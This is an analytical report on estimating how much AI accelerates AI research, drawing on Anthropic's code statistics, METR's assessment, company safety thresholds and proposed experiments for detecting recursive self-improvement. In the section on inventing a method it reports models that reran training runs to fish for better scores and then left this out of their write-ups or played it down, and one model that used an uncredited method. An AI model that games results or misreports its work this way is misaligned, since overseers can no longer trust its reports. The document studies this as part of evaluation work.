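| Releases | 4 | 4 | 1.00 |
| Median days from first commit to release | 15 | 17 | 1.13 |
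| Changes undone or urgently repaired | 9 | 15 | 1.67 |

Pull requests opened but not merged have risen from 20 a month to 60, which suggests a problem in review. Finished issues have risen by 15%, less than merges, so some of the merged work was either unplanned or not what the issues needed. The four releases reflect a weekly schedule, so their number is not very informative. Users wait two days longer for a typical change, and the share of merged changes that later need undoing or urgent repair has risen from 5% to about 6%.

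The 15% rise in finished issues is the best single figure in this table, provided that the issues are no smaller than before. The company can check this by having engineers estimate the size of a random sample of issues from both periods, without knowing which period each issue came from. It should also subtract the change over the same months at teams that had not yet adopted the tool. If those teams finished 5% more issues, the effect of AI is about ten percentage points.

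Managers should avoid turning any one row into a target. He and colleagues recommend pairing any output goal with goals for how many changes people review and how thoroughly. They also advise deciding in advance which changes may skip human review. The comparison should include costs too. At the company they studied, spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times.

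A table like this can suggest where work is piling up, and an experiment can test whether that stage is limiting output. The company could give half of its teams, chosen at random, an extra reviewer for two months without changing their coding tools. If those teams finish more issues than the others, review was holding them back. If their review queues shrink but they finish no more issues, something else is limiting them, perhaps testing or deciding what to build.

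## Working out how much faster AI research goes

AI companies improve their models by running experiments, which take computing power and judgement as well as code. The eightfold growth in Anthropic's code therefore doesn't mean its AI progress is eight times as fast. In a July 2026 note, Kwa tried to work out what the growth does imply about the speed of progress. He says Claude checked his mathematics but no other person did.

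Kwa first estimates researcher uplift, which he defines as how many times faster everyone would have to do everything, without AI, to achieve what they now achieve with it. He then estimates the R&D speedup, or how much faster research goes as a whole. The speedup is smaller than the uplift because faster researchers still have to share the same computers.

### From code to researchers

Suppose researchers spent half of their time coding before AI, and AI helps them with nothing else. Kwa chose one half because it was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable. The Cobb-Douglas function, which earlier valued four times the code at twice the output, then gives

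researcher uplift = M^s

where M is the growth in code output and *s* is the share of time people used to spend coding. For Anthropic this is 8^0.5, or about 2.8×.

Cobb-Douglas assumes that the elasticity of substitution, σ, between code and other research work is 1. Nobody has measured it, so Kwa repeats the calculation for other values with the CES formula for uplift in value. That formula requires β, which is how many times as fast people code per hour. Anthropic reports how much code its staff produce, which also depends on how many hours they spend coding. If they divide their time as well as possible, the two are related by

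M = β^σ ÷ [(1 − s) + s × β^(σ − 1)]

For each σ, Kwa finds the coding speed that would produce eight times the code, then calculates the uplift.

| σ | Researcher uplift | Coding speedup | Hours of coding in an eight-hour day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.56× | 114× | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 2.75× | 23.3× | 1.4 |
| 0.7 | 2.80× | 12.5× | 2.6 |
| 1 | 2.83× | 8× | 4 |
| 1.5 | 2.86× | 5.7× | 5.6 |
| 2 | 2.91× | 4.8× | 6.6 |
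| 3 | 3.07× | 4.2× | 7.6 |

The uplift stays within 3% of 2.83× between σ = 0.5 and σ = 2 because two effects nearly cancel. If code is a poor substitute for other work, people spend little time coding, so they must be coding extremely fast to produce eight times as much code, and they have many hours left for everything else. If code is a good substitute, they spend most of the day coding, so a much smaller speedup explains the eightfold output.

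This makes the amount of code more informative than the speed of coding. If Anthropic had reported that its staff code eight times as fast, the uplift would range from 2.2× at σ = 0.5 to 4.5× at σ = 2.

The close agreement is partly luck, though. Kwa shows that the effect of a small change in σ is proportional to −ln M + (ln M)² ÷ 2, which is zero when M is about 7.4, very near Anthropic's figure of 8. If Anthropic's code output reached 50 times the old level, the same equations would give an uplift of 3.7× at σ = 0.5 and 13.5× at σ = 2, so the method will become less useful if output keeps growing.

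### Two estimates of σ

Kwa also uses the table to set a lower limit on σ. At σ = 0, the two kinds of work are perfect complements, and even instant coding could only double how much code people choose to write. At σ = 0.3, Anthropic's staff would spend 17 minutes of an eight-hour day coding. Kwa thinks it reasonable that they code less than 23 times as fast as before and spend more than 17% of their time (1.4 hours a day) coding, which would put σ at 0.5 or higher.

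Demirer and colleagues, in their study of GitHub, estimated an elasticity of only 0.25. In Kwa's equations, this would require a coding speedup of about 272×:

M = 272^0.25 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 272^−0.75) = 4.06 ÷ 0.507 = 8.0

Staff would then spend about seven minutes a day coding, which is hard to believe. But the two elasticities describe different inputs, so they don't contradict each other. Kwa's σ concerns a researcher's code and the rest of her work, such as planning experiments and discussing results. She can move hours between the two, and can sometimes settle a question by coding a quick experiment instead of holding a meeting. The GitHub estimate concerns the output of one stage of software production and the human effort needed to move it to the next stage.

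Kwa's lower limit also depends on treating every line of code as equally useful. A σ of 0.25 requires a coding speedup of about 31× if Anthropic's useful code has grown only 4.4 times, but a plausible 6× if it has grown 2.5 times. The eightfold figure therefore can't rule out strong complementarity until someone establishes how much of the new code is useful.

### How much of the code counts

When researchers spend half their time coding, the uplift is below 2× if useful code has grown less than fourfold. For growth to be that low, half of the lines that Anthropic's engineers now merge would have to be padding or nearly worthless.

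Wordiness alone could come close to this. Kwa's rough correction for wordiness leaves 4.4 times as much code and gives an uplift of 2.1×, but the correction is uncertain enough that the uplift could be anywhere from about 1.8× to 2.6×.

Kwa then drops the assumption that AI speeds up all code equally. He divides code into low-stakes, such as a script for a chart, and high-stakes, such as the program that runs a large experiment. He assumes the speedup on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code, and that neither kind can easily replace the other. If researchers used to split their coding time evenly between the two and now write eight times as much code, they write low-stakes code about 23 times as fast and high-stakes code 2.8 times as fast, for an uplift of 2.5×. Other splits Kwa considers plausible give 2.3× to 2.7×, or 1.8× to 2.1× after the correction for wordiness.

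Some of the new code may also do things that hardly matter. The CES function partly accounts for this, because each additional line adds less value than the one before, but people may write even more low-value code than it predicts. Nate Rush, a co-author of METR's developer trials, gives this problem more weight than Kwa does. In a comment included in Kwa's note, Rush supposes that AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it has very little value. Useful code would then have grown only about 2.5 times, and Rush thinks "the argument falls apart". He finds a 2× uplift plausible but objects to drawing so much from a single metric.

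The share of research time that used to go into coding matters just as much, and Kwa admits to substantial uncertainty about it. The Cobb-Douglas formula gives these uplifts for different combinations:

| Growth in useful code | 30% of time on coding | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8× (all lines count equally) | 1.9× | 2.8× | 4.3× |
| 4.4× (corrected for wordiness) | 1.6× | 2.1× | 2.8× |
| 2.5× (Rush's supposition) | 1.3× | 1.6× | 1.9× |

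The table shows much more uncertainty than the narrow range for σ suggests. Rush also points out that Anthropic averages its code over everyone who contributed any in the past twelve months, so the growth could be concentrated in jobs that have little to do with research.

### Coding because it is fun

Kwa's method infers the value of code partly from how much of it people choose to write, so it works only if they choose well. They may write more code than is useful, because directing agents can be more enjoyable than planning an experiment and a company may encourage its staff to use agents.

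Suppose AI makes a researcher's coding eight times as fast, and σ is 0.5. If she divided her time optimally, she would now code for about a quarter of the day, and her uplift would be 2.2×. But she enjoys coding with agents and still codes for half of the day. She produces eight times as much code and no more of anything else, so her total output, calculated with the CES function, is only 1.8 times what it was. Kwa's method, applied to her eightfold code output with the same σ, would give an uplift of 2.75×.

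Kwa expects this error to grow as the tools improve, whereas wordiness probably inflates the count by a fairly constant factor. He finds the objection plausible but thinks all the problems together are unlikely to bring the uplift below 2×. His central estimate for coding agents alone is about 2.5×.

If AI also made everything except coding 1.3 times as fast, the original 2.8× speedup would rise to 3.2×. Kwa takes the 4× that Anthropic's staff reported in March 2026 as a sign that AI helps with more than code, although he discounts self-reports.

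### Adding computing power

Even a researcher who works three times as fast may have to wait just as long for an experiment to finish. To allow for this, Kwa borrows a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, published in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

R&D speedup = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (growth in computing power for experiments)^0.45

The exponents add up to 1, so doubling both inputs doubles the speed of research. Holding computing power constant isolates the effect of AI tools. An uplift of 2.83× then speeds up research by a factor of 2.83^0.55, or about 1.8×. Doubling the speed of research requires an uplift of 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5×.

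Anthropic's public statements usually concern the pace of AI progress as a whole, which also depends on the size of the training runs that produce new models. Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and the other third to more computing power for training. Faster researchers speed up only the first part:

speedup of AI progress = 2/3 × R&D speedup + 1/3

By this formula, an uplift of 2.83× makes AI progress about 1.5 times as fast, and an uplift of 5.3× makes it twice as fast. Kwa's threshold of 3.5× is therefore too low for judging when AI progress itself will double in speed.

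The exponents are judgements and have not been measured. Redwood Research also considers an exponent of either 0.3 or 0.7 for researchers somewhat plausible, with the remainder for computing power.

| Exponent for researchers | R&D speedup at 2.83× uplift | Speedup of AI progress at 2.83× | Uplift that doubles R&D speed | Uplift that doubles the pace of AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4× | 1.2× | 10× | 21× |
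| 0.55 | 1.8× | 1.5× | 3.5× | 5.3× |
| 0.7 | 2.1× | 1.7× | 2.7× | 3.7× |

The formula is also a Cobb-Douglas function, so it assumes that faster researchers can always make up for a shortage of computing power. If the two are complements, the gain has a ceiling. With an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5 and the same weights, an uplift of 2.83× would speed up R&D by about 1.6×, and no uplift could speed it up by more than 2.2×. Greenblatt thinks the relationship is closer to Cobb-Douglas, at least for increases of less than about 30×.

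The supply of computing power is growing too. Kwa estimates that it triples each year, which by itself raises the total input to research by a factor of about 1.6 (3^0.45). If researcher uplift reached 3.5× over two years while computing power grew eightfold, R&D would go about five times as fast. AI's help to researchers would account for only a factor of two, so a company that tracked only this part would report far less acceleration than it had.

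### What Anthropic and Google report

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports the model's safety tests, said the acceleration from AI was "well short of" a sustained doubling of the company's overall pace of progress. Kwa sees no conflict with his estimate of 2.8×, because it is for uplift per researcher. Greenblatt's formula supports him, since it converts that 2.8× into 1.5× for AI progress as a whole.

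Another statement in the same system card is harder to reconcile with the formula. Anthropic estimated that doubling its pace of progress would take an uplift about ten times as large as the one it observed. If the observed uplift was the 4× from its staff poll, doubling the pace would take about 40×. That would require an exponent for researchers of around 0.25, below the lowest value that Redwood Research considers plausible. The statement makes more sense if Anthropic did not take the 4× literally. Greenblatt guessed at the time, with low confidence, that the uplift was about 1.55×, and he criticised Anthropic for not explaining what it had asked in its survey.

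Anthropic's estimates rose over the following months. In its July system card for Claude Opus 5, the company still judged that the model "does not cross our threshold for dramatic AI-attributable acceleration". In its public risk report in August, it wrote that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR, which read the private version, calculated that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

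The public wording was accurate, but a reader could have taken "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean 1.2× as easily as 1.97×. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic had also become less sure of its assessment, because its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements in the models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speedup at 1.5× or more in September.

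Google's October report on Gemini 4 Argon found no significant acceleration. Google may have gained less than Anthropic, or it may require more before it calls an acceleration significant. Mowshowitz considers a speedup of around 2× consistent with what both OpenAI and Anthropic have been saying.

### An outside estimate of 2×

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 people and reviewing internal data. They measured how fast the models were improving and then asked how much of any change was due to AI, whereas Kwa had started with an input, code, and calculated its effect on progress.

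METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the score has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but it would not be surprised by 1.3× or 3×.

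The estimate drops to 1.4× when METR includes models from other developers. Anthropic's earlier models may have scored below their true ability, which would exaggerate the later growth. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The choice of models matters within Anthropic too. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump with Mythos and otherwise steady progress, but that the models Anthropic has kept internal make that view harder to defend.

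METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If so, AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. By Greenblatt's formula, this requires a researcher uplift of about 3.8×, which is more than Kwa's 2.8× for code alone and close to what Anthropic's staff guessed in March. The agreement with the staff's guess is encouraging, but the formula adds little support because its result depends heavily on the exponent for researchers. With an exponent of 0.7, the required uplift would be 2.8×, and with 0.3 it would be more than 11×.

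The 80% is also disputed. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. But companies also use computing power for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to increase their computing power in proportion. If researcher uplift and computing power for experiments both double, R&D goes twice as fast by Greenblatt's formula. Doubling uplift alone would make it only 1.46 times as fast (2^0.55), so less than half of the extra speed comes directly from AI. Tadepalli also puts AI's share below 50%.

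His argument assumes that Anthropic did what it had reason to do, and it needs data to confirm this. It also depends on how one assigns credit. If Anthropic bought the additional computing power only because AI had enabled its researchers to use it, one could reasonably count some of the resulting gain as an indirect effect of AI.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep confidential information from helping other AI developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain how to combine it.

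### Data that would narrow the range

Anthropic could collect several of the missing numbers without a large study. The most useful would be how its researchers divide their time now and how they divided it before they had agents. The old division would replace Kwa's assumed 50%. Anthropic could work out σ from the change, provided that people divide their time sensibly.

Anthropic could estimate how much of the code counts by asking managers which changes, in a random sample of merged ones, they would have paid someone to write by hand. It could correct for wordiness by comparing the length of the code for similar features from 2024 and 2026. The company should report both results separately for research staff, since faster work on billing software doesn't improve a model.

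In September 2026, Anthropic began to publish some internal measurements. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers the share of the company's AI R&D done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates computing power. The share done by AI attracted the most attention, for example in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026). But a share of research work is no easier to convert into speed than a share of code. Redwood Research points out that having AI do 90% of the work can be far less useful than making everyone ten times as fast.

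The allocation of computing power is more directly relevant to the dispute over METR's 80%. Quarterly figures since early 2024 on how much computing power was available for experiments would show whether the amount grew faster once researchers had better tools, as it must have for Tadepalli's argument to hold.

The exponents would still be guesses, and they affect the answer more than anything else in the last step. Anthropic could estimate them by giving some randomly chosen research teams twice their usual computing power for a few months. If the exponent for computing power is 0.45, those teams should make progress about 1.4 times as fast as the others, and if it is 0.7, about 1.6 times as fast. Detecting that difference would take many teams and a reliable way to score their progress, and each team would have to be free to use the extra computing power as it chose. Anthropic plans to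 give outside evaluators from several organisations the same kind of access as its own risk assessment teams, so the evaluators could check the results even if the company kept the details confidential.

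## What would show that AI is building its successors

METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed doesn't show that AI is building its own successors. A company can improve its models twice as fast with AI's help while people still make every important decision. Anthropic defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its successor fully autonomously, and wrote in mid-2026 that "we are not there yet". People who say that AI is "building itself" often mean something weaker, and the evidence needed depends on what they mean.

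| Version of the claim | What people still do | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| AI types the code | Decide what to build and check the result | Records of who wrote the merged code |
| AI carries out experiments that people specify | Choose the question and the measure of success | AI reaches set goals at least as well as skilled people do |
| AI chooses the experiments | Set the general aim and judge the findings | AI's choices lead to findings as valuable as those of good researchers |
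| AI produces a better model without human direction | Supply money and computers | A new model beats the old one, and no person made the key decisions |

AI already types most of the code at Anthropic, where its share of merged lines passed 80% in May 2026. That share does not help us judge the other three versions.

AI may also automate some jobs within a company more than others. Epoch AI lists more than sixty AI research tasks in six categories and rates how far current AI automates each one on a scale from 0 to 5. The average rating could be high even if one task rated near 0 delays all the others.

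### What the companies' thresholds measure

The largest AI companies publish safety frameworks that name the abilities that would oblige them to take more precautions. Anthropic's current threshold for AI research dates from July 2026. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) breaks it into two conditions. First, Anthropic must see, or expect to see, its models' overall capabilities improve at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research. Second, the acceleration must plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from more computing power or other inputs.

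Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment of Anthropic, concluded on 6 November that the company had already crossed the threshold. Four days later, Anthropic amended the prospectus for its share sale to say the same, though on different grounds. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based its decision on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before the amendment, puts that model below the threshold but calls the assessment uncertain. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's models had crossed its early warning threshold by mid-July.

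Google DeepMind and OpenAI each have two thresholds. The table quotes them from the 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

| Company and threshold | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Progress doubles, plausibly because of AI |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI speeds up AI progress substantially compared with historical rates |
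| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI algorithms, at about the same total cost |
| OpenAI, "High" | AI helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would, compared with 2024 |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | AI is a superhuman research scientist, or a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

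FutureSearch, a forecasting company, notes that Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both of Google DeepMind's levels as not reached.

Reaching OpenAI's "High" level would be evidence that AI carries out work people specify. Google DeepMind's automation level comes closest to AI producing a better model by itself, because a team that improves algorithms also has to choose its experiments. The speed thresholds are harder to interpret, because excellent assistants could double the pace without choosing any experiments, while an AI system that replaced a whole team at the same cost and speed would not change the pace. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for missing the possibility that AI substantially accelerates research before fully automating it.

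Anthropic's threshold is also easier to cross than it may sound, because a forecast is enough to meet the condition on speed, and a plausible explanation is enough for the one on causes. That makes sense for a warning, which should come early. But the 10 November announcement is evidence of what Anthropic expects, and only indirect evidence of what its models have done.

### Carrying out experiments that people specify

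Anthropic gives each new model the same program, which trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible without failing a set of correctness checks. The new model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and that Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

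The models can be fairly compared with each other because they all started from the same code. Comparing them with people is less reliable, since Anthropic doesn't report how far someone would get in a week. The company also warns against reading 52× as a speedup of real training, because the result depends on how much the starting code can be improved. Engineers have already spent years tuning the code that trains large models.

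If AI were making optimisation this much easier everywhere, public records of optimisations should show it. METR's note *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) collected data on publicly reported discoveries. It found that discoveries of security flaws had accelerated sharply and mathematical results somewhat, but optimisations had not accelerated dramatically. The note acknowledges that AI companies may be keeping their best optimisations secret, so this is weak evidence against a large effect inside those companies.

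METR's time horizons cover a wider range of work. METR collects tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people take to complete each one. It then has an AI model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × (log(horizon) − log(task length))))

The number β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When a task is as long as the horizon, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 50%. So a two-hour horizon means the model completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

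By early 2026, METR had few tasks hard enough to test the best models. In January, METR (2026) had enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, but only 31 of them took people eight hours or more. This made its estimates of models' time horizons depend increasingly on how it analysed the results. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one statistical mistake had lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

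Horizons had still grown quickly. For its own models, Anthropic cites METR figures of about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, near the limit of what its tasks could measure. If horizons kept doubling about every four months, as they have recently, a 16-hour horizon would reach 160 hours, a working month, in a little over a year. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues added longer tasks and found that models were still improving rapidly on tasks where a program can check the answer.

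An unreliable model is much more useful when its answers can be checked automatically. A model that succeeds half the time will probably succeed at least once in five attempts (97%, if the attempts are independent), and an automatic test can pick out the attempt that worked. Without such a test, somebody has to judge all five. If a project has ten steps in a row, each with a 50% chance of success, and nobody notices a failure, the chance that every step succeeds is about one in a thousand.

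METR also gave models tasks that call for judgement. It asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The evidence that AI can carry out well-specified experiments is therefore strong, at least where a program can check the result.

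### Choosing what to try next

In April 2026, Anthropic published a project in which Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety: whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings with one another. Anthropic scored them by how much of a performance gap they closed:

share recovered = (result − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

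The floor is how well the weak supervisor does alone, and the ceiling is how well the strong model does when it learns from correct answers. Two researchers recovered about 23% of the gap between the floor and the ceiling in roughly a week, while the agents recovered 97%. If the floor were 60% accuracy and the ceiling 80%, the researchers would have reached 64.6% and the agents 79.4%.

The agents designed every experiment, so they chose what to try. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, which turned an open question into a search for a high score. The agents also worked for 800 hours in total, perhaps ten times as long as the two researchers, and used about $18,000 of computing power. That is cheap for a research result, and a company that can easily buy that much work doesn't need the agents to be efficient. The more serious weakness is that, according to Anthropic, the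 result "didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models", so the agents may have found methods that suit the small test and little else.

Anthropic's other test concerns single decisions. The company reviewed sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers had used Claude Code to investigate open-ended problems. It found 129 moments when the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed various Claude models only the work up to that point, and asked each what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the person had the better idea. It chose the model's idea 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5 and 64% for Mythos Preview.

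Since Anthropic picked these moments because the researcher had made a poor choice, almost any sensible alternative had a good chance of winning. The company therefore repeated the test at 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, and there the models won only about 20% of the time. Suppose a fraction *p* of all decisions resemble the poor ones, and the rest resemble the good ones. Claude would then have the better idea in

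0.64 × p + 0.20 × (1 − p)

of cases. This exceeds one half only if *p* is above 68%, so Claude would be the better guide overall only for researchers who go wrong at more than two-thirds of their decisions.

The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure alone, because both models faced the same moments. It suggests that newer models are better at noticing when an investigation is going wrong. The judge was a Claude model and may share the preferences of the models it judged, although its verdicts at the 127 good moments show that it does not simply favour Claude. With 129 moments, chance alone could move the 64% by about eight points either way.

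A model that can spot a researcher's mistakes would be useful well before it could replace her, as long as she can tell its good suggestions from its bad ones. The model would then be a good adviser, but the researcher would still be choosing the experiments.

### Inventing a method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether models could go through the whole process of invention. Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 hours each on graphics processors, cut them off from the internet, and asked them to beat a strong existing method by inventing a technique for the later stages of training an AI model. It compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. SDPO was published too recently for either model to have learned about it in training.

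GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain by a generous measure. But it slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% when Epoch AI compared scores after similar amounts of time and excluded changes that broke the rules of the task. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would produce a better score. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its final write-up mentioned them only in passing. Sol's final write-up left out its own reruns.

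Newer models came out before Epoch AI had finished its report, and the SDPO paper was probably in their training data. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with a method based on part of SDPO that it did not credit. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original result, so the models had trouble both finding a good idea and making it work.

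The test covers a single successful invention. Most ideas that researchers try never become a published method, so a typical research team given the same 3,000 hours might also have fallen far short of SDPO. A fairer comparison would give several teams of people the same starting code and computing power. Even so, an AI system that improves itself without direction would have to produce such successes fairly often, and these models did not produce one.

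In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents without an automatic score. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers and had authors from each paper grade the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when data in a table no longer resemble the data a model learned from. The agents had six days, $3,000 for model use, and separate funds for experiments.

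Both authors rejected the agents' papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. Yet the agents had done all the engineering, including large literature reviews and hundreds of experiments, and had fixed almost every technical fault without help. This surprised the researchers' colleagues, nine of eleven of whom had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

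The agents' initial ideas resembled the ones the authors had started with, so they were not the main problem either. But the agents tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped them when the results looked bad, and settled for something weaker. Neither agent spent half of its budget, and the one studying personas stopped exploring after five of the 42 hours it had set aside. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats and carried on.

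Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. GPT-5.6 Sol was given one of the same questions and failed in nearly all of the same ways, so the weakness does not seem limited to one model. Both models are older than the best ones available by December 2026.

Grading by the original authors is still better evidence than acceptance at a conference. When two committees at the NeurIPS conference reviewed the same papers, each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. Someone who submits ten weak papers, each with a 10% chance of acceptance, has a 65% chance of getting at least one accepted and need not mention the rejections.

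### Holding computing power and staff fixed

None of these tests shows whether AI is speeding up a company's progress in improving its models, because that progress depends on everything the company does. The evidence would have to be faster progress with the same computing power and number of researchers. A company could test for this by keeping one research group's staff and computing power fixed, letting the group use each new model as it arrives, and measuring how long each further gain of the same size takes.

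The group would have to keep going for several generations of models. Suppose the first gain takes 12 months, and better AI then makes research 1.5 times as fast.

| | First gain | Second gain | Third gain | Fourth gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI helps once and then no further | 12 months | 8 months | 8 months | 8 months |
| Each generation speeds up research 1.5 times again | 12 months | 8 months | 5.3 months | 3.6 months |

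After two gains, a single step up looks the same as a process that feeds on itself. If the process does feed on itself and the pattern never broke, all later gains, however many, would come within 36 months of the start, which is why people speak of an intelligence explosion. METR's estimate for Anthropic compares one year with the period before it, so it can't show which of the two is happening.

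*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides that process into three links: better models supply more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. METR's findings persuaded Davidson that the first link is much stronger than he had thought, but he considers the evidence on the second modest. Progress has roughly doubled without a shortage of computing power, which rules out the strictest views about bottlenecks, but a shortage could still appear later. Even this inference is doubtful if Anthropic enlarged its computing power as its researchers became more productive, as Tadepalli argues, because the doubling would then be little guide to what would happen with a fixed supply.

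Only the companies can run such a group, although outside evaluators could confirm that its budget stayed fixed. The result could mislead in either direction. Progress may speed up because a new approach has made improvements easier to find, as Davidson thinks happened with reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts. The group would also benefit from what other researchers published in the meantime. But some methods may work only in very large models, and a group with a fixed budget would never discover them.

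### Taking AI away

An experiment could avoid many of these problems by randomly choosing which teams lose access to AI, then comparing them with teams that keep it, over the same months and with the same computing power. Both groups would benefit equally from new ideas in the field, so if the teams without AI progressed half as fast, AI would be responsible for the difference.

A company competing with others is unlikely to give up its best tools for long. It could instead restrict some teams to a model from a year earlier, which would show how much that year's improvements contributed. The restriction would need to last at least a few months, because researchers who expect to get their tools back in three weeks can postpone the work that needs them. Lost practice at coding by hand would make AI's contribution look larger than it is.

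Taking AI away from a company's researchers shows how much the company depends on it, but not whether AI is in charge, since research would also slow down if staff lost their search engines. To distinguish dependence from control, a company could vary whether people or AI choose the experiments, as well as which of them carries the experiments out. The scores below are invented.

| Who chooses the experiments | Who carries them out | Progress in three months |
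|---|---|---|
| People | People | 10 |
| People | AI | 20 |
| AI | AI | 16 |

In this example, AI doubles progress by doing the work, but that progress falls by a fifth when AI also chooses the experiments, because it chooses worse ones than people would. If the last row matched or beat the one above it, that would be good evidence that AI can choose experiments. The company would need reviewers to score each team's findings without knowing whether people or AI chose the experiments. It would also have to keep the agents from seeing colleagues' notes and plans, because the agents might otherwise score well by picking ideas that people had already had.

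### Records of who decided

Companies could learn a good deal without an experiment by keeping records while they build a model. For each change in the final version, the records would show who proposed it, who chose to test it, who judged the result, and who could have stopped it.

Public accounts are much vaguer. Kirgis and colleagues note that OpenAI advertised in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to train a smaller model, Luna, and saved researchers several weeks. This doesn't show that one model built another, because "helped" could mean anything from fixing scripts to designing the training, and the 81-page system card doesn't mention Sol's contribution.

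Even detailed records can mislead. A researcher who approves every proposal within seconds is recorded as the decision-maker, although the AI system made the choice. Conversely, an agent may be recorded as leading a project when a person set its goal, budget and measure of success. Counting decisions also treats them as equally important. If agents make 95 small choices and people make five that account for most of the improvement, the agents' 95% share is as misleading as a share of code.

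A company could account for how much each change to the training recipe matters by removing the changes one at a time and measuring how much worse the model becomes. It could then report what share of the improvement came from ideas that AI proposed and people did not substantially alter. That share would be harder to calculate if some changes work only in combination. Outside auditors could check a random sample of the records against the original messages, provided they had more freedom to publish than Anthropic gave METR.

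### Testing improvements at full scale

Researchers test most ideas on small models because large ones cost too much. Some ideas that work on a small model do not improve a large one, as in the supervision project. An AI system that improved only small test models would not be building its successor.

The clearest test is to train two full-sized models that differ only in the change that AI invented. Since a single full-sized run can occupy much of a company's computing power, companies would more likely test the change on a series of smaller models, each several times as large as the last, and see whether the benefit persists. If a method saves 20% of the training cost in the smallest model, 12% in the next and 5% in the one after, it will probably save little at full size.

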